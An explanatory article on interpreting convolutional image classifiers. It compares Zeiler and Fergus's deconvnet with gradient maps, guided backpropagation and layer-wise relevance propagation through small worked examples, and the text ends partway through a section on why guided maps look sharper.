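# Explaining a convolutional network's decisions by layer-wise inversion, compared with relevance propagation

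## What a map of a network's decision is meant to show

A convolutional neural network takes the pixels of an image and computes a score for each label in a list. It does this through a stack of layers, and training on labelled images sets the numbers, called weights, that the layers use. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". Even if the label is right, the network could have based it on the lawn behind the dog. The usual explanation is a map, which is meant to show which pixels led to the label. A map is an array with one value per pixel, displayed as an image the same size as the photograph. Papers also call it a heatmap, a saliency map or an attribution map.

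One group of methods computes the map by sending a signal backwards through the trained network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation approximately undo each layer, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score of a class at each layer.

A cruder method is to hide parts of the image and watch the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". The "pomeranian" label evidently depended on the face, while the ball supported "tennis ball" even when the face was visible.

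Maps do not always agree with common sense or with each other. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows a photograph of a dog next to a book. A standard network labels the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. One map highlights the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book, while a map made by another method highlights only the book. Nobody has a correct map to compare them with, so to judge them a reader must first know what each is supposed to measure. That depends on what the network computes in its forward pass and what information a signal sent backward through it can carry.

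### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, so a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer passes small filters over this grid. In an example from Stanford's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights, plus a constant called the bias. The layer places the filter on a patch of the image, multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, and records the sum of the products and the bias. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. In this example, the result is a 28 × 28 grid called a feature map, which is different from a map that explains a decision. Each number in the grid is the output, or activation, of one unit.

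A single row of pixels is enough to show what a filter does. The row 2, 2, 9, 9, 2, 2 is dark with a bright bar in the middle. A filter with weights (1, 0, −1) gives 2 − 9 = −7 on the first three-pixel patch, and −7, −7, 7, 7 across all four patches. It responds positively where brightness falls from left to right and negatively where it rises. The network learns such weights during training. Filters in the first layer typically come to respond to edges and blotches of colour, and those in higher layers to larger patterns such as honeycombs or wheels.

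The rectifier, or ReLU, follows the convolution and computes max(0, *x*), which replaces every negative number with zero. The responses −7, −7, 7, 7 become 0, 0, 7, 7. We can't tell from the zeros alone whether the filter found a strong edge of the wrong kind or nothing.

Many networks then shrink the grid by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window. In an example from *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), 2 × 2 windows reduce a 4 × 4 grid to a 2 × 2 grid. The upper-left window holds two 1s, a 5 and a 6, so pooling keeps the 6. The other three windows yield 8, 3 and 4. Pooling discards the other twelve numbers and doesn't preserve where in its window each remaining number was. Any method that puts a signal back in its place needs a record of those positions, called switches.

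The last layers are usually fully connected, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below, regardless of their position in the image. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the first of five convolutional layers applies 96 filters of 7 × 7 to a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. The five layers together reduce the crop to 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, which are passed to fully connected layers. The final layer has one unit per class, whose output is the class score, also called a logit.

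Class scores can be any size, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*P*(c) = exp(*S*(c)) / Σ exp(*S*(k)), with the sum over all classes k.

If a network's scores for an image are 3 for "dog", 2 for "ball" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 67%. Changing the image so that the scores of "ball" and "cat" each fall by one raises that probability to 84%, even though the score of "dog" stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for images that would best represent a class. They maximised the class score because the search can also raise the probability by suppressing the other classes. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. A map that starts from the probability likewise mixes in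 everything that counts against "ball" and "cat", whereas one that starts from the class score concerns only "dog".

### Backpropagation and the derivative for a pixel

The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. One could estimate it by raising one colour value of a pixel a little, running the network again and dividing the change in the score by the change in that value. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, this would take 150,528 extra runs, whereas backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass.

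Backpropagation works because each step needs only a local rule. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, uses the function *f* = (*x* + *y*) · *z* with *x* = −2, *y* = 5 and *z* = −4. The forward pass gives a sum of 3 and a result of −12. The backward pass starts at the output with a signal of 1. The derivative of a product with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the signal is −4 at the sum and 3 at *z*. Addition leaves the signal unchanged, so it is −4 at both *x* and *y*. Raising *x* by 0.1 to −1.9 makes the sum 3.1 and the result −12.4, a change of −0.4, which matches the derivative of −4.

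The layers of a convolutional network follow the same pattern, in which every step multiplies the signal arriving from above by its own local derivative:

- A weighted sum, whether in a convolutional or a fully connected layer, sends the signal to each input multiplied by that input's weight. An input that feeds several units adds up what comes back from them.
- A rectifier lets the signal through where its input was positive in the forward pass and stops it elsewhere.
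- Max-pooling sends the signal to the largest number in the window. In the pooling example above, a signal that arrives at the output 6 goes entirely to the 6 in the upper left window, and the two 1s and the 5 beside it receive nothing.

Training uses backpropagation to find out how to adjust the weights, starting from a measure of the network's error. To make a gradient map, one leaves the weights unchanged and backpropagates from a class score down to the pixels. The map is the array of derivatives of that score with respect to the pixel values. Each pixel of a colour image has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude and dropped its sign.

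### Three questions

"Which pixels led to this?" is ambiguous, and maps of the same decision can differ because they answer different versions of it.

A gradient map shows sensitivity, meaning which small changes to the image would alter the score. Simonyan and colleagues write that a large derivative marks the pixels "which need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". They expected such pixels to coincide with the object, and their maps located objects well enough to enter a localisation contest. But a pixel that could change the score need not be one that produced it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish what makes an image more or less a car from what makes it a car. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point with a picture of a rooster.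 The gradient map shows where changing the picture would raise or lower the network's score for "rooster", which is not where the evidence for "rooster" lies.

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to see "what input pattern originally caused a given activation", and the activation could belong to any unit in any layer, not only to a class. One unit in the fifth layer responded most strongly to nine images that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass, which was in the background of all nine. Knowing what excites a unit is useful, but it does not establish what decided the label. In a photograph of a car from the same paper, the strongest feature in the fifth layer was the lettering on the car, but hiding the wheel reduced the class probability most. Even a faithful reconstruction of the strongest feature would therefore have missed the part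 of the car that mattered most to the classification.

A map of contributions shows how much of the score each pixel accounts for. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) ask for one number per pixel such that the numbers sum, at least approximately, to the output. A positive number is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. Because the numbers sum to the output, we can also add them up over a region. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that did this for the box around an object and for the rest of the image, to measure how much of the score came from the background.

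A function with two inputs shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Let *f* = 2*a* − *b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so *f* = 5.

| | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the input | 3 | 1 | |
| Derivative (sensitivity) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Derivative × input (contribution) | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The contributions add up to the output, while the derivatives add up to 1, which is how much the output rises when both inputs increase by 1. The derivatives therefore don't divide the output between the inputs. If *a* falls to zero, its contribution is zero but its derivative is still 2. Adding 100 to the function, to give 2*a* − *b* + 100, would raise the output to 105 without changing the derivatives, which helps show why Bach and colleagues deny any direct relation between a function's value at a point and its derivatives there.

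Multiplying the derivative by the input also divides the score exactly among the pixels for some real networks. Montavon and colleagues show that this holds for any rectifier network without biases. A pixel then contributes if it is present in the image and the network reacts to it. "Present" here means that the pixel's value is not zero, and zero is not always black. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from each input, as is common, so in their network a pixel of exactly average colour would contribute nothing, however much it mattered to the shape of the dog.

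Reconstruction needs a slightly richer example, because what excites a unit depends on the data as well as the weights. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives one. Two pixels contain the same disturbance, such as a change in lighting, and only the first also contains the quantity the model should detect. The right weights are (1, −1), since the subtraction removes the disturbance. If the quantity is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the pixels are (4, 3) and the output is 1. The derivatives are (1, −1). The detected pattern is (1, 0), because the second pixel contains only the disturbance. Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives contributions of (4, −3). The value for the second pixel is therefore −1, 0 or −3, depending on whether the map shows derivatives, the detected pattern or contributions, and all three are correct.

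According to Kindermans and colleagues, gradient maps describe the function, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are meant to show the signal, and LRP is meant to attribute the output to the inputs, though a method may not achieve its purpose. Kindermans and colleagues would multiply the weights by the detected pattern alone, which makes the contributions (1, 0) instead of (4, −3), so the right way to divide a score is debatable even with two pixels.

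### Who proposed the methods

The earliest of these methods used gradients. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation of a single decision as the gradient of the class probability and used it, for example, to show how a classifier told a handwritten 2 from an 8. Zeiler and others proposed the deconvolutional network (deconvnet) in 2010 as a way to learn features without labels, and in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used it to examine networks that were already trained. Within weeks, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps for large convolutional networks and noted that the deconvnet differs from backpropagation only at the rectifiers. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues) introduced guided backpropagation in December 2014, after finding that the deconvnet gave no sharp pictures for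 the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. Bach and colleagues submitted their paper on LRP in May 2014 and published it in July 2015. Montavon and colleagues cite work by Landecker and others on hierarchical networks as a forerunner of the idea of passing a score down through a network.

The phrase "layer-wise inversion" comes from the LRP paper, where Bach and colleagues use it for Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet and say that it is "based on a different principle" from their own method. The deconvnet descends from a method for reconstructing the input image, whereas LRP tries to reconstruct the classifier's decision. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), much the same group, compared gradient maps, the deconvnet and LRP, and objected that no formula connects the values in a deconvnet map to the network's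 output.

According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different design, have since taken over, but the old methods are still in use. *Feature salience* (2026) reports tests of the deconvnet and two forms of LRP on images with and without a watermark, and on images of differing brightness.

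## Running a deconvnet from one unit back to the pixels

A deconvnet is a second network that runs in the opposite direction to the trained one, from features to pixels. It reuses the trained network's filters, so nobody has to train it, and it turns the activity of a single unit into a map. Zeiler and Fergus attached a deconvnet layer to every layer of their network, which let them start from any unit. The steps are:

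1. Run the image through the trained network and keep the activations of every layer.
2. At each max-pooling layer, record where in each window the largest number was. These positions are the switches.
3. Choose a unit or a class score, keep its value, and set everything else in its layer to zero.
4. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch gives, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
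5. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
6. Filter: apply the layer's transposed filters, which gives a signal for the layer below.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 down to the pixels, leaving out step 4 where a layer has no pooling.

A class score has neither pooling nor a rectifier after it, so its signal goes straight to step 6. Step 5 is included because a rectifier network never has negative activations, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed activations to be valid ones. No rectifier follows the last filter, so the finished map can contain negative values. The downward pass uses no biases, and none of its three repeated steps corresponds to the contrast normalisation in their network.

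### Unpooling and the transposed filter

In the earlier pooling example, the 6 was the largest number in its window, so the switch records its position, at the bottom right. On the way down, the deconvnet places the signal arriving from above, here a 4, in that position rather than restoring the 6.

| | Window in the forward pass | Window after unpooling |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom row | 5, 6 | 0, 4 |

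The 5 was nearly as large as the 6, but it is lost. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the zeros only fill positions about which the deconvnet has no information. Without the switch, the 4 could go in any of the four corners. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) built a network that works back from features to images without switches. It always puts the value in the top left corner and relies on the trained filters that follow to reconstruct the image from there.

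The edge filter (1, 0, −1) shows what transposing does. Its rectified responses to the row 2, 2, 9, 9, 2, 2 were 0, 0, 7, 7. The third unit computed its 7 from pixels three to five. The transposed filter multiplies that 7 by each weight and sends the results, 7, 0 and −7, back to the same pixels. For a single unit in the first layer, the map is therefore a copy of the filter, scaled by the response and placed over the unit's input pixels.

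If all four responses go back together, each pixel adds up what it receives, and the result is 0, 0, 7, 7, −7, −7. Sliding the reversed filter (−1, 0, 1) over the responses, with zeros added at the ends, gives the same numbers. A two-dimensional filter is reversed by flipping it both vertically and horizontally. The returned row shows the fall in brightness at the right edge of the bar. The left edge is missing because the rectifier removed the negative responses. The row also doesn't show the pixels' original brightness.

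### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with three inputs and three hidden units is enough to follow a signal through more than one layer. Let the input be *x* = (3, 1, 2), and let

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = ReLU(2) = 2

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃) = ReLU(3) = 3

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₃) = ReLU(−1) = 0

*f* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1.

Here *f* plays the part of a class score. Its value is 1, so the backward pass starts with a signal of 1.

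| Step | Signal |
|---|---|
| Start at *f* | 1 |
| Filter with the weights of *f* | (2, −1, 1) at *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ |
| Rectify | (2, 0, 1) |
| Filter with the weights of the hidden units | (2, −1, −1) at *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ |

In the last step, *h*₁ sends 2 to *x*₁ and −2 to *x*₂, while *h*₃ sends 1 to *x*₂ and −1 to *x*₃. The sums at *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 2, −1 and −1.

The most active hidden unit, *h*₂, drops out because it has a negative weight in *f*, so the map omits the strongest evidence against the class. The unit *h*₃ was inactive in the forward pass and added nothing to the score, but it still passes down a signal that produces the entire −1 at *x*₃. The output of the deconvnet's rectifier depends only on the signal coming down, while other rules also depend on whether the unit was active.

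This backward pass does not depend on the input, so with a starting signal of 1, the map would be (2, −1, −1) for any *x*. In a network with max-pooling, the switches differ from image to image, and Zeiler and Fergus say they make each reconstruction resemble a piece of the original photograph. A network without pooling has no switches, which limits what a deconvnet can show.

### Why the result is not an inverse

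The map (2, −1, −1) is a poor reconstruction of the input (3, 1, 2), partly because of the transposed filter. A single unit with filter (1, 2) and input (3, 1) outputs 3 + 2 = 5. The transposed filter multiplies 5 by each weight and returns (5, 10), so the second pixel is now the larger one, although it was the smaller one in the input. Passing (5, 10) through the filter again gives 25 instead of 5.

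Dividing by 5, the sum of the squared weights, corrects the size and gives (1, 2), which does produce an output of 5. But so do (3, 1), (5, 0) and every other pair for which *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 5, so the output alone does not determine the input. Adding the output of a second unit with a different filter would determine it. If the two filters were also at right angles and of length one, the transposed filters would be an exact inverse. Trained filters generally do not have this property, and the rectifier and the pooling discard more information.

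In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input can be recovered from its output. For each convolutional layer in nine networks, they fitted the best linear map from the layer's output at one position back to the input patch at that position. In seven of the networks, among layers with filters wider than one pixel, this map recovered nearly all the variance of the patches in the first layer but only 10 to 40% in the last. Larger, non-linear decoders recovered more where the layer was a real bottleneck, and neighbouring outputs, which the method leaves out, would add something too. Even so, a deconvnet's transposed filter is a linear map that wasn't fitted to recover the patches, so it can't be expected to beat the fitted map on a single patch.

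Recovery depended mainly on how much a layer compresses its input. A layer that outputs more numbers at each position than it takes in loses almost nothing, however deep it is. But recovery can differ even between layers whose filters have the same shape. Spiridonov and colleagues compared four ResNet50 layers that all reduce 1,152 numbers to 128. Recovery ranged from 38% to 85%, because the patches in some layers vary in far fewer than 1,152 independent ways.

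Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, addresses the same fault in ordinary backpropagation, which also uses transposed weights. The backward signal follows the right connections but does not estimate the activations in the layer below. Shu runs many images through the network and, at selected points, fits a matrix that turns the backward signal into the best guess at the actual activations. Shu then passes the guess forward again and uses the mismatch to adjust it. In the two-pixel example, the fitted matrix would reflect which of the pairs that give 5 are typical. Shu does not treat the resulting picture as proof of what decided the label, and tests that separately by intervening on the features inside the network.

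### Descent from networks that reconstructed images

The name "deconvolutional network" comes from models that did aim to reproduce the image. In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described an image *y* as a sum of feature maps *z*, each convolved with a filter *f*. Many combinations of feature maps give the same image, so they looked for one in which most entries are zero, by minimising

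(λ/2) · ‖Σ *z*ₖ ∗ *f*ₖ − *y*‖² + Σ |*z*ₖ|,

where the asterisk stands for convolution, both sums run over the feature maps, and λ sets how much accuracy counts against sparseness. The model had no forward pass. To find the features of a new image, one had to solve this optimisation problem, and to learn the filters, Zeiler and colleagues alternated between improving the feature maps and improving the filters. Further layers treated the feature maps below as their image. Trained on photographs of cities without any labels, the third layer came to contain boxes, parallel lines and groups of T-junctions.

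That model did no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added pooling, along with the switches, in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. In the earlier model, each layer reconstructed only the layer beneath it, so higher layers were less and less strongly connected to the pixels. The 2011 model instead made every layer reconstruct the image itself, through the filters and switches of all the layers below. For each image and layer, ten rounds of optimisation adjusted the features to reduce the error at the pixels, set small values to zero and updated the switches.

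Zeiler and colleagues could then project one strong fourth-layer activation down to the image. For a photograph of a woman, one activation produced the left eye, the mouth and the left shoulder, and another produced mostly the hair. All the activations together reproduced the photograph sharply. This worked because they had optimised the features to reconstruct the image when projected down.

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus kept the downward path of the 2011 model but took the features from a network trained to classify. The 2011 model had optimised its features so that projecting them down would accurately reconstruct the photograph. The classifier's training adjusted its filters to get labels right, and no step optimised the features for reconstruction. Zeiler and Fergus also added the rectifier to the downward path. In the 2011 model, the projection consisted only of filtering and unpooling,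 and features could be negative.

### What Zeiler and Fergus used it for

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. To find out what a feature map responded to, they searched the validation images for its nine strongest activations and ran the deconvnet from each one separately. They did this for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5, and printed each map's nine reconstructions beside the patches of photograph they came from.

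Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to classes, responding to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. The patches differed from each other more than the reconstructions did, which helped show what a unit was responding to. One fifth-layer unit responded to grass, for example, but someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a common object in the foreground. Nine examples out of 50,000 images are still a narrow basis, because they show what activates a unit most strongly, not how it responds to an ordinary photograph.

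Zeiler and Fergus ran the deconvnet repeatedly during training and saw that lower-layer features settled within a few passes through the training data. Upper-layer features took 40 to 50 passes, which was an argument against stopping early.

Zeiler and Fergus's most practical result was a change to the design of the network that Krizhevsky and others had used to win the ImageNet contest in 2012. The network's first layer used filters of 11 × 11 pixels and moved them four pixels at a time. These filters had picked up very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and some were "dead", showing no pattern. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained false regular patterns, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the large steps. When they reduced the filters to 7 × 7 and the step to two pixels, the false patterns disappeared.

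The redesigned network's top five labels missed the right one on 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1% for their copy of the old network. Only part of the credit belongs to the deconvnet. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be viewed as small images without a backward pass. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smaller filters and steps. Still, the deconvnet's pictures of the second layer pointed to a specific fault in the old network.

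### Checking the pictures by covering the image

Zeiler and Fergus argued that, because the network had learned to tell classes apart, the reconstructions would not only describe units but also "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". We can check this claim against their grey-square experiment. For three photographs, they ran the deconvnet from the layer 5 feature map with the strongest response. For each position of the square, they recorded the map's total activity and the probability of the correct class.

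The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvnet had drawn. This supports the map as an account of the unit. The class probability was a different matter:

| Photograph | Strongest feature in layer 5 | What the correct class depended on most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Lettering on the car | The wheel |
| Dog with people | The people's faces | The dog |

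The image of the dog with people shows the same mismatch as the car image. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier using several feature maps, so the strongest one may not be the one that matters for the class. Starting from the class score avoids this mismatch but doesn't solve the problem of *h*₂ and *h*₃ in the small network above.

Three photographs are a small sample, and the grey square can itself affect the result. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the square's colour affects which regions seem important. Convolutional networks are also very sensitive to edges, and a plain square adds four. Other researchers have filled the square with random pixel values to reduce the risk of introducing a new feature.

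Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images to test whether the network treats the same part of different dogs alike. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part, and noted which features in a layer rose and which fell. They then counted how often these changes disagreed between photographs. In layer 5 the disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses, against 0.107 for random parts, so covering an eye or nose had a fairly consistent effect from dog to dog. In layer 7 the gap was much smaller, with 0.068 to 0.069 for eyes and noses and 0.073 for random parts. They suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds. The results agree with the dog faces in the deconvnet pictures, and the test does not depend on any backward pass.

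### Reconstructing the image from the features

Other methods do try to recover the input. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) distinguish the deconvnet, which traces how a network arrived at an output, from their own method, which examines what information about the image the output preserves. A method that examines this may use only the features. The deconvnet also uses the switches from all the layers in between, and these come directly from the photograph. The position of a crisp outline in a deconvnet map may therefore come from the switches, even if the chosen unit holds no information about where the outline was.

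Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network's features for the new image match those of the original. They add a penalty that favours natural-looking images, with moderate pixel values and smooth areas, because many images match about equally well. For the unit with filter (1, 2) and output 5, a search that penalised large values would settle near (1, 2), which gives the right output but is not the true input, (3, 1).

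They applied this to every layer of a network much like Krizhevsky's. The convolutional layers produced recognisable photographs that grew fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers produced parts of the object in new arrangements, for example several flamingos of different sizes where the photograph had one. The network computed nearly the same features for all these images as for the original. When they reconstructed an image from the 1,000 class scores, its features differed from the target by 8.5% of the typical distance between two images. With a much weaker penalty the error fell to 5.3%, but the image barely resembled anything natural. Much of what makes these reconstructions look right therefore comes from the penalty.

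Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to predict the image from the features. Because they penalised the squared error at each pixel, the network's best prediction is the average of all the images that could have produced those features. If the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 2) both gave an output of 5 and were equally common, the prediction would be (2, 1.5). Details that the features do not determine come out blurred, so the amount of blur shows how much detail is missing from the features. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search.

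For the higher layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions lost colour and position completely, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough positions of objects even from the class scores. The features must therefore have contained this information. A search that only has to match the features can fail to recover it if it has little effect on them, while training a network on pixel error favours using it.

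Recent methods use a generative model to produce a sharp image in place of the blurred average. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a classifier's last feature maps to steer a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps. They rebuilt 10,000 photographs this way and gave the results back to the classifier. The top label matched the original's in 63% of cases for ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and in 76% for the newer ConvNeXt. When they first averaged the feature maps over all positions, the figure for ResNet50 dropped to 22%, so much of the information the model needed was in the features' positions. Even with the full feature maps, ResNet50's top label changed in 37% of cases, so a convincing photograph can still fail to reproduce the decision.

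Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, account for the missing information with a network that predicts, from the features alone, an average image and how uncertain each part of it is. A generative model then turns a random draw from that range into a finished image. Given an output of 5, such a method would ideally return (3, 1) on some draws and (1, 2) on others. On five recent networks, its images were perceptually closer to the originals than those of earlier methods. The method is meant for people who need to view an image when only its features are available, so plausible detail is welcome. Such detail would be a defect in an explanation, because a reader can't tell whether it came from the features or the generative model.

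A feature can also be recoverable without mattering to the decision. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that inputs can be recovered even from heavily disturbed features, notably in the lower and middle layers of the VGG19 network, which suggests that the features hold the same information many times over. Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest class scores to zero and reconstructed the image from the remaining 995, then did the reverse and kept only the top five. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the many low scores and little on the top five, which include the score for the label the network gives.

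## Choosing what passes back through the rectifiers

Zeiler and Fergus built the deconvnet to reconstruct activity rather than compute derivatives, but most of its steps produce the same numbers as backpropagation. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures for each type of layer and found that they differ only at the rectifier.

### Filtering and unpooling match backpropagation

For a convolution, let *X* be the layer's input, *K* its filter and *X*′ = *X* ∗ *K* its output. The derivative of a unit or class score *f* with respect to the input is

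∂*f*/∂*X* = ∂*f*/∂*X*′ ∗ *K̂*,

where *K̂* is the filter flipped in both directions. The deconvnet's filtering step does the same to its own signal.

The flip arises because each pixel feeds several units. In the earlier edge-filter example, the fourth pixel feeds the second, third and fourth units with weights −1, 0 and 1, which is the filter (1, 0, −1) in reverse. Given the same signals, backpropagation therefore returns the same values as the deconvnet.

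At max-pooling, backpropagation sends the whole signal to the position of the largest number in the window, and the switch records that same position. In fully connected layers, both procedures multiply the signal by the same weights.

Some networks, including Zeiler and Fergus's, also normalise contrast between layers. Backpropagation differentiates this step and the deconvnet skips it, but Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that the choice hardly affects the pictures. The deconvnet also starts from the unit's activation, while backpropagation starts from 1. A positive starting value only scales the map, but a negative class score would reverse every sign, and the deconvnet's rectifiers would then pass the signals they should block. It is therefore safer to start from 1.

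### Three rules for one layer

Let *x* be the number that enters a rectifier in the forward pass, and *R* the signal that reaches the rectifier from above in the backward pass. Let pos(*x*) be 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The signal that continues downwards is:

- *R* · pos(*x*) for the gradient
- *R* · pos(*R*) for the deconvnet
- *R* · pos(*x*) · pos(*R*) for guided backpropagation

In the small network from the previous section, *f* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃, so the signals that reach the three hidden units are 2, −1 and 1. For the input (3, 1, 2), the rules give:

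| | Forward input *x* | Signal *R* | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *h*₂ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *h*₃ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Map | | | (2, −3, −1) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −2, 0) |

All three rules pass the signal at *h*₁, which contributes (2, −2, 0) to the map. Guided backpropagation passes nothing else.

The unit *h*₂ is active but has a negative weight in *f*, so only the gradient passes its signal, which adds (0, −1, −1). The unit *h*₃ is inactive but has a positive weight, so only the deconvnet passes its signal, which adds (0, 1, −1). The gradient and the deconvnet both give *x*₃ a value of −1, but this is a coincidence, because the gradient's value comes from *h*₂ and the deconvnet's comes from *h*₃.

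Changing the input shows which value describes the network's behaviour. Raising *x*₃ from 2 to 2.1 raises *h*₂ to 3.1, leaves *h*₃ at zero and lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. The score falls because of *h*₂, at the rate the gradient gives, whereas the guided map gives *x*₃ a value of zero.

### Why Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals

Springenberg and colleagues trained a network of twelve convolutional layers on ImageNet. It had no max-pooling and instead shrank its grids by moving some filters two or more pixels at a time. The deconvnet could show the patterns that units in the first three layers respond to, but not those for the higher layers.

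In Springenberg and colleagues' explanation, a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which can be reconstructed from the filters alone. A unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so no single picture can represent them all, and the backward pass needs information about the particular photograph. Backpropagation gets this information from the forward pass by sending signals only through units that the photograph activated. Their method kept this restriction, and they suggested that the pattern of active units replaces the missing switches. Their tests with and without switches were consistent with this.

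Springenberg and colleagues also kept the deconvnet's condition, which blocks negative signals at the rectifiers. A negative signal means that the unit at that rectifier lowers the activation of the unit under study, and they wanted to see what excites the unit under study. They described the condition as extra guidance from the higher layers, hence the name guided backpropagation. Their reason is sound for learning what a hidden unit detects but weaker for explaining a class score, since the units that lower the score are part of the decision.

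Springenberg and colleagues compared the three rules on the strongest unit in the last convolutional layer and on the strongest class score. They judged the pictures by eye and reported a "striking difference in image quality" in favour of guided backpropagation. It also produced cleaner pictures than the deconvnet for a network trained with max-pooling, even though the deconvnet had the switches it was designed to use.

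Other researchers describe the pictures similarly. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied all three rules to a photograph of a tabby cat, using the 16-layer network VGG-16. The gradient map was very noisy. The deconvnet map was recognisable but had an odd texture, and the guided map was cleaner, with some of the background gone. Grün and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures on VGG-16, for photographs of a bird and a saxophone.

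### Where the sharpness comes from

Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same combination of rules and tested which part of it matters. They ran eight backward procedures on one photograph of a trilobite. Each procedure paired one of two ways of unpooling (to the recorded position or to the centre of the window) with one of four treatments of the rectifier (the three rules above or letting every signal through). The edges of the trilobite appeared only when the procedure blocked negative signals. Blocking signals at inactive units as well made the picture much sharper, while unpooling to the recorded position rather than the centre improved it only slightly.

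Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation that the small network can illustrate. They measure how closely a map *M* resembles the input *x* by the cosine of the angle between them,

⟨*M*, *x*⟩ / (‖*M*‖ ‖*x*‖),

which is 1 if the map is a scaled copy of the input and 0 if the two are at right angles. For the input (3, 1, 2), it is 0.07 for the gradient, 0.33 for the deconvnet and 0.38 for guided backpropagation.

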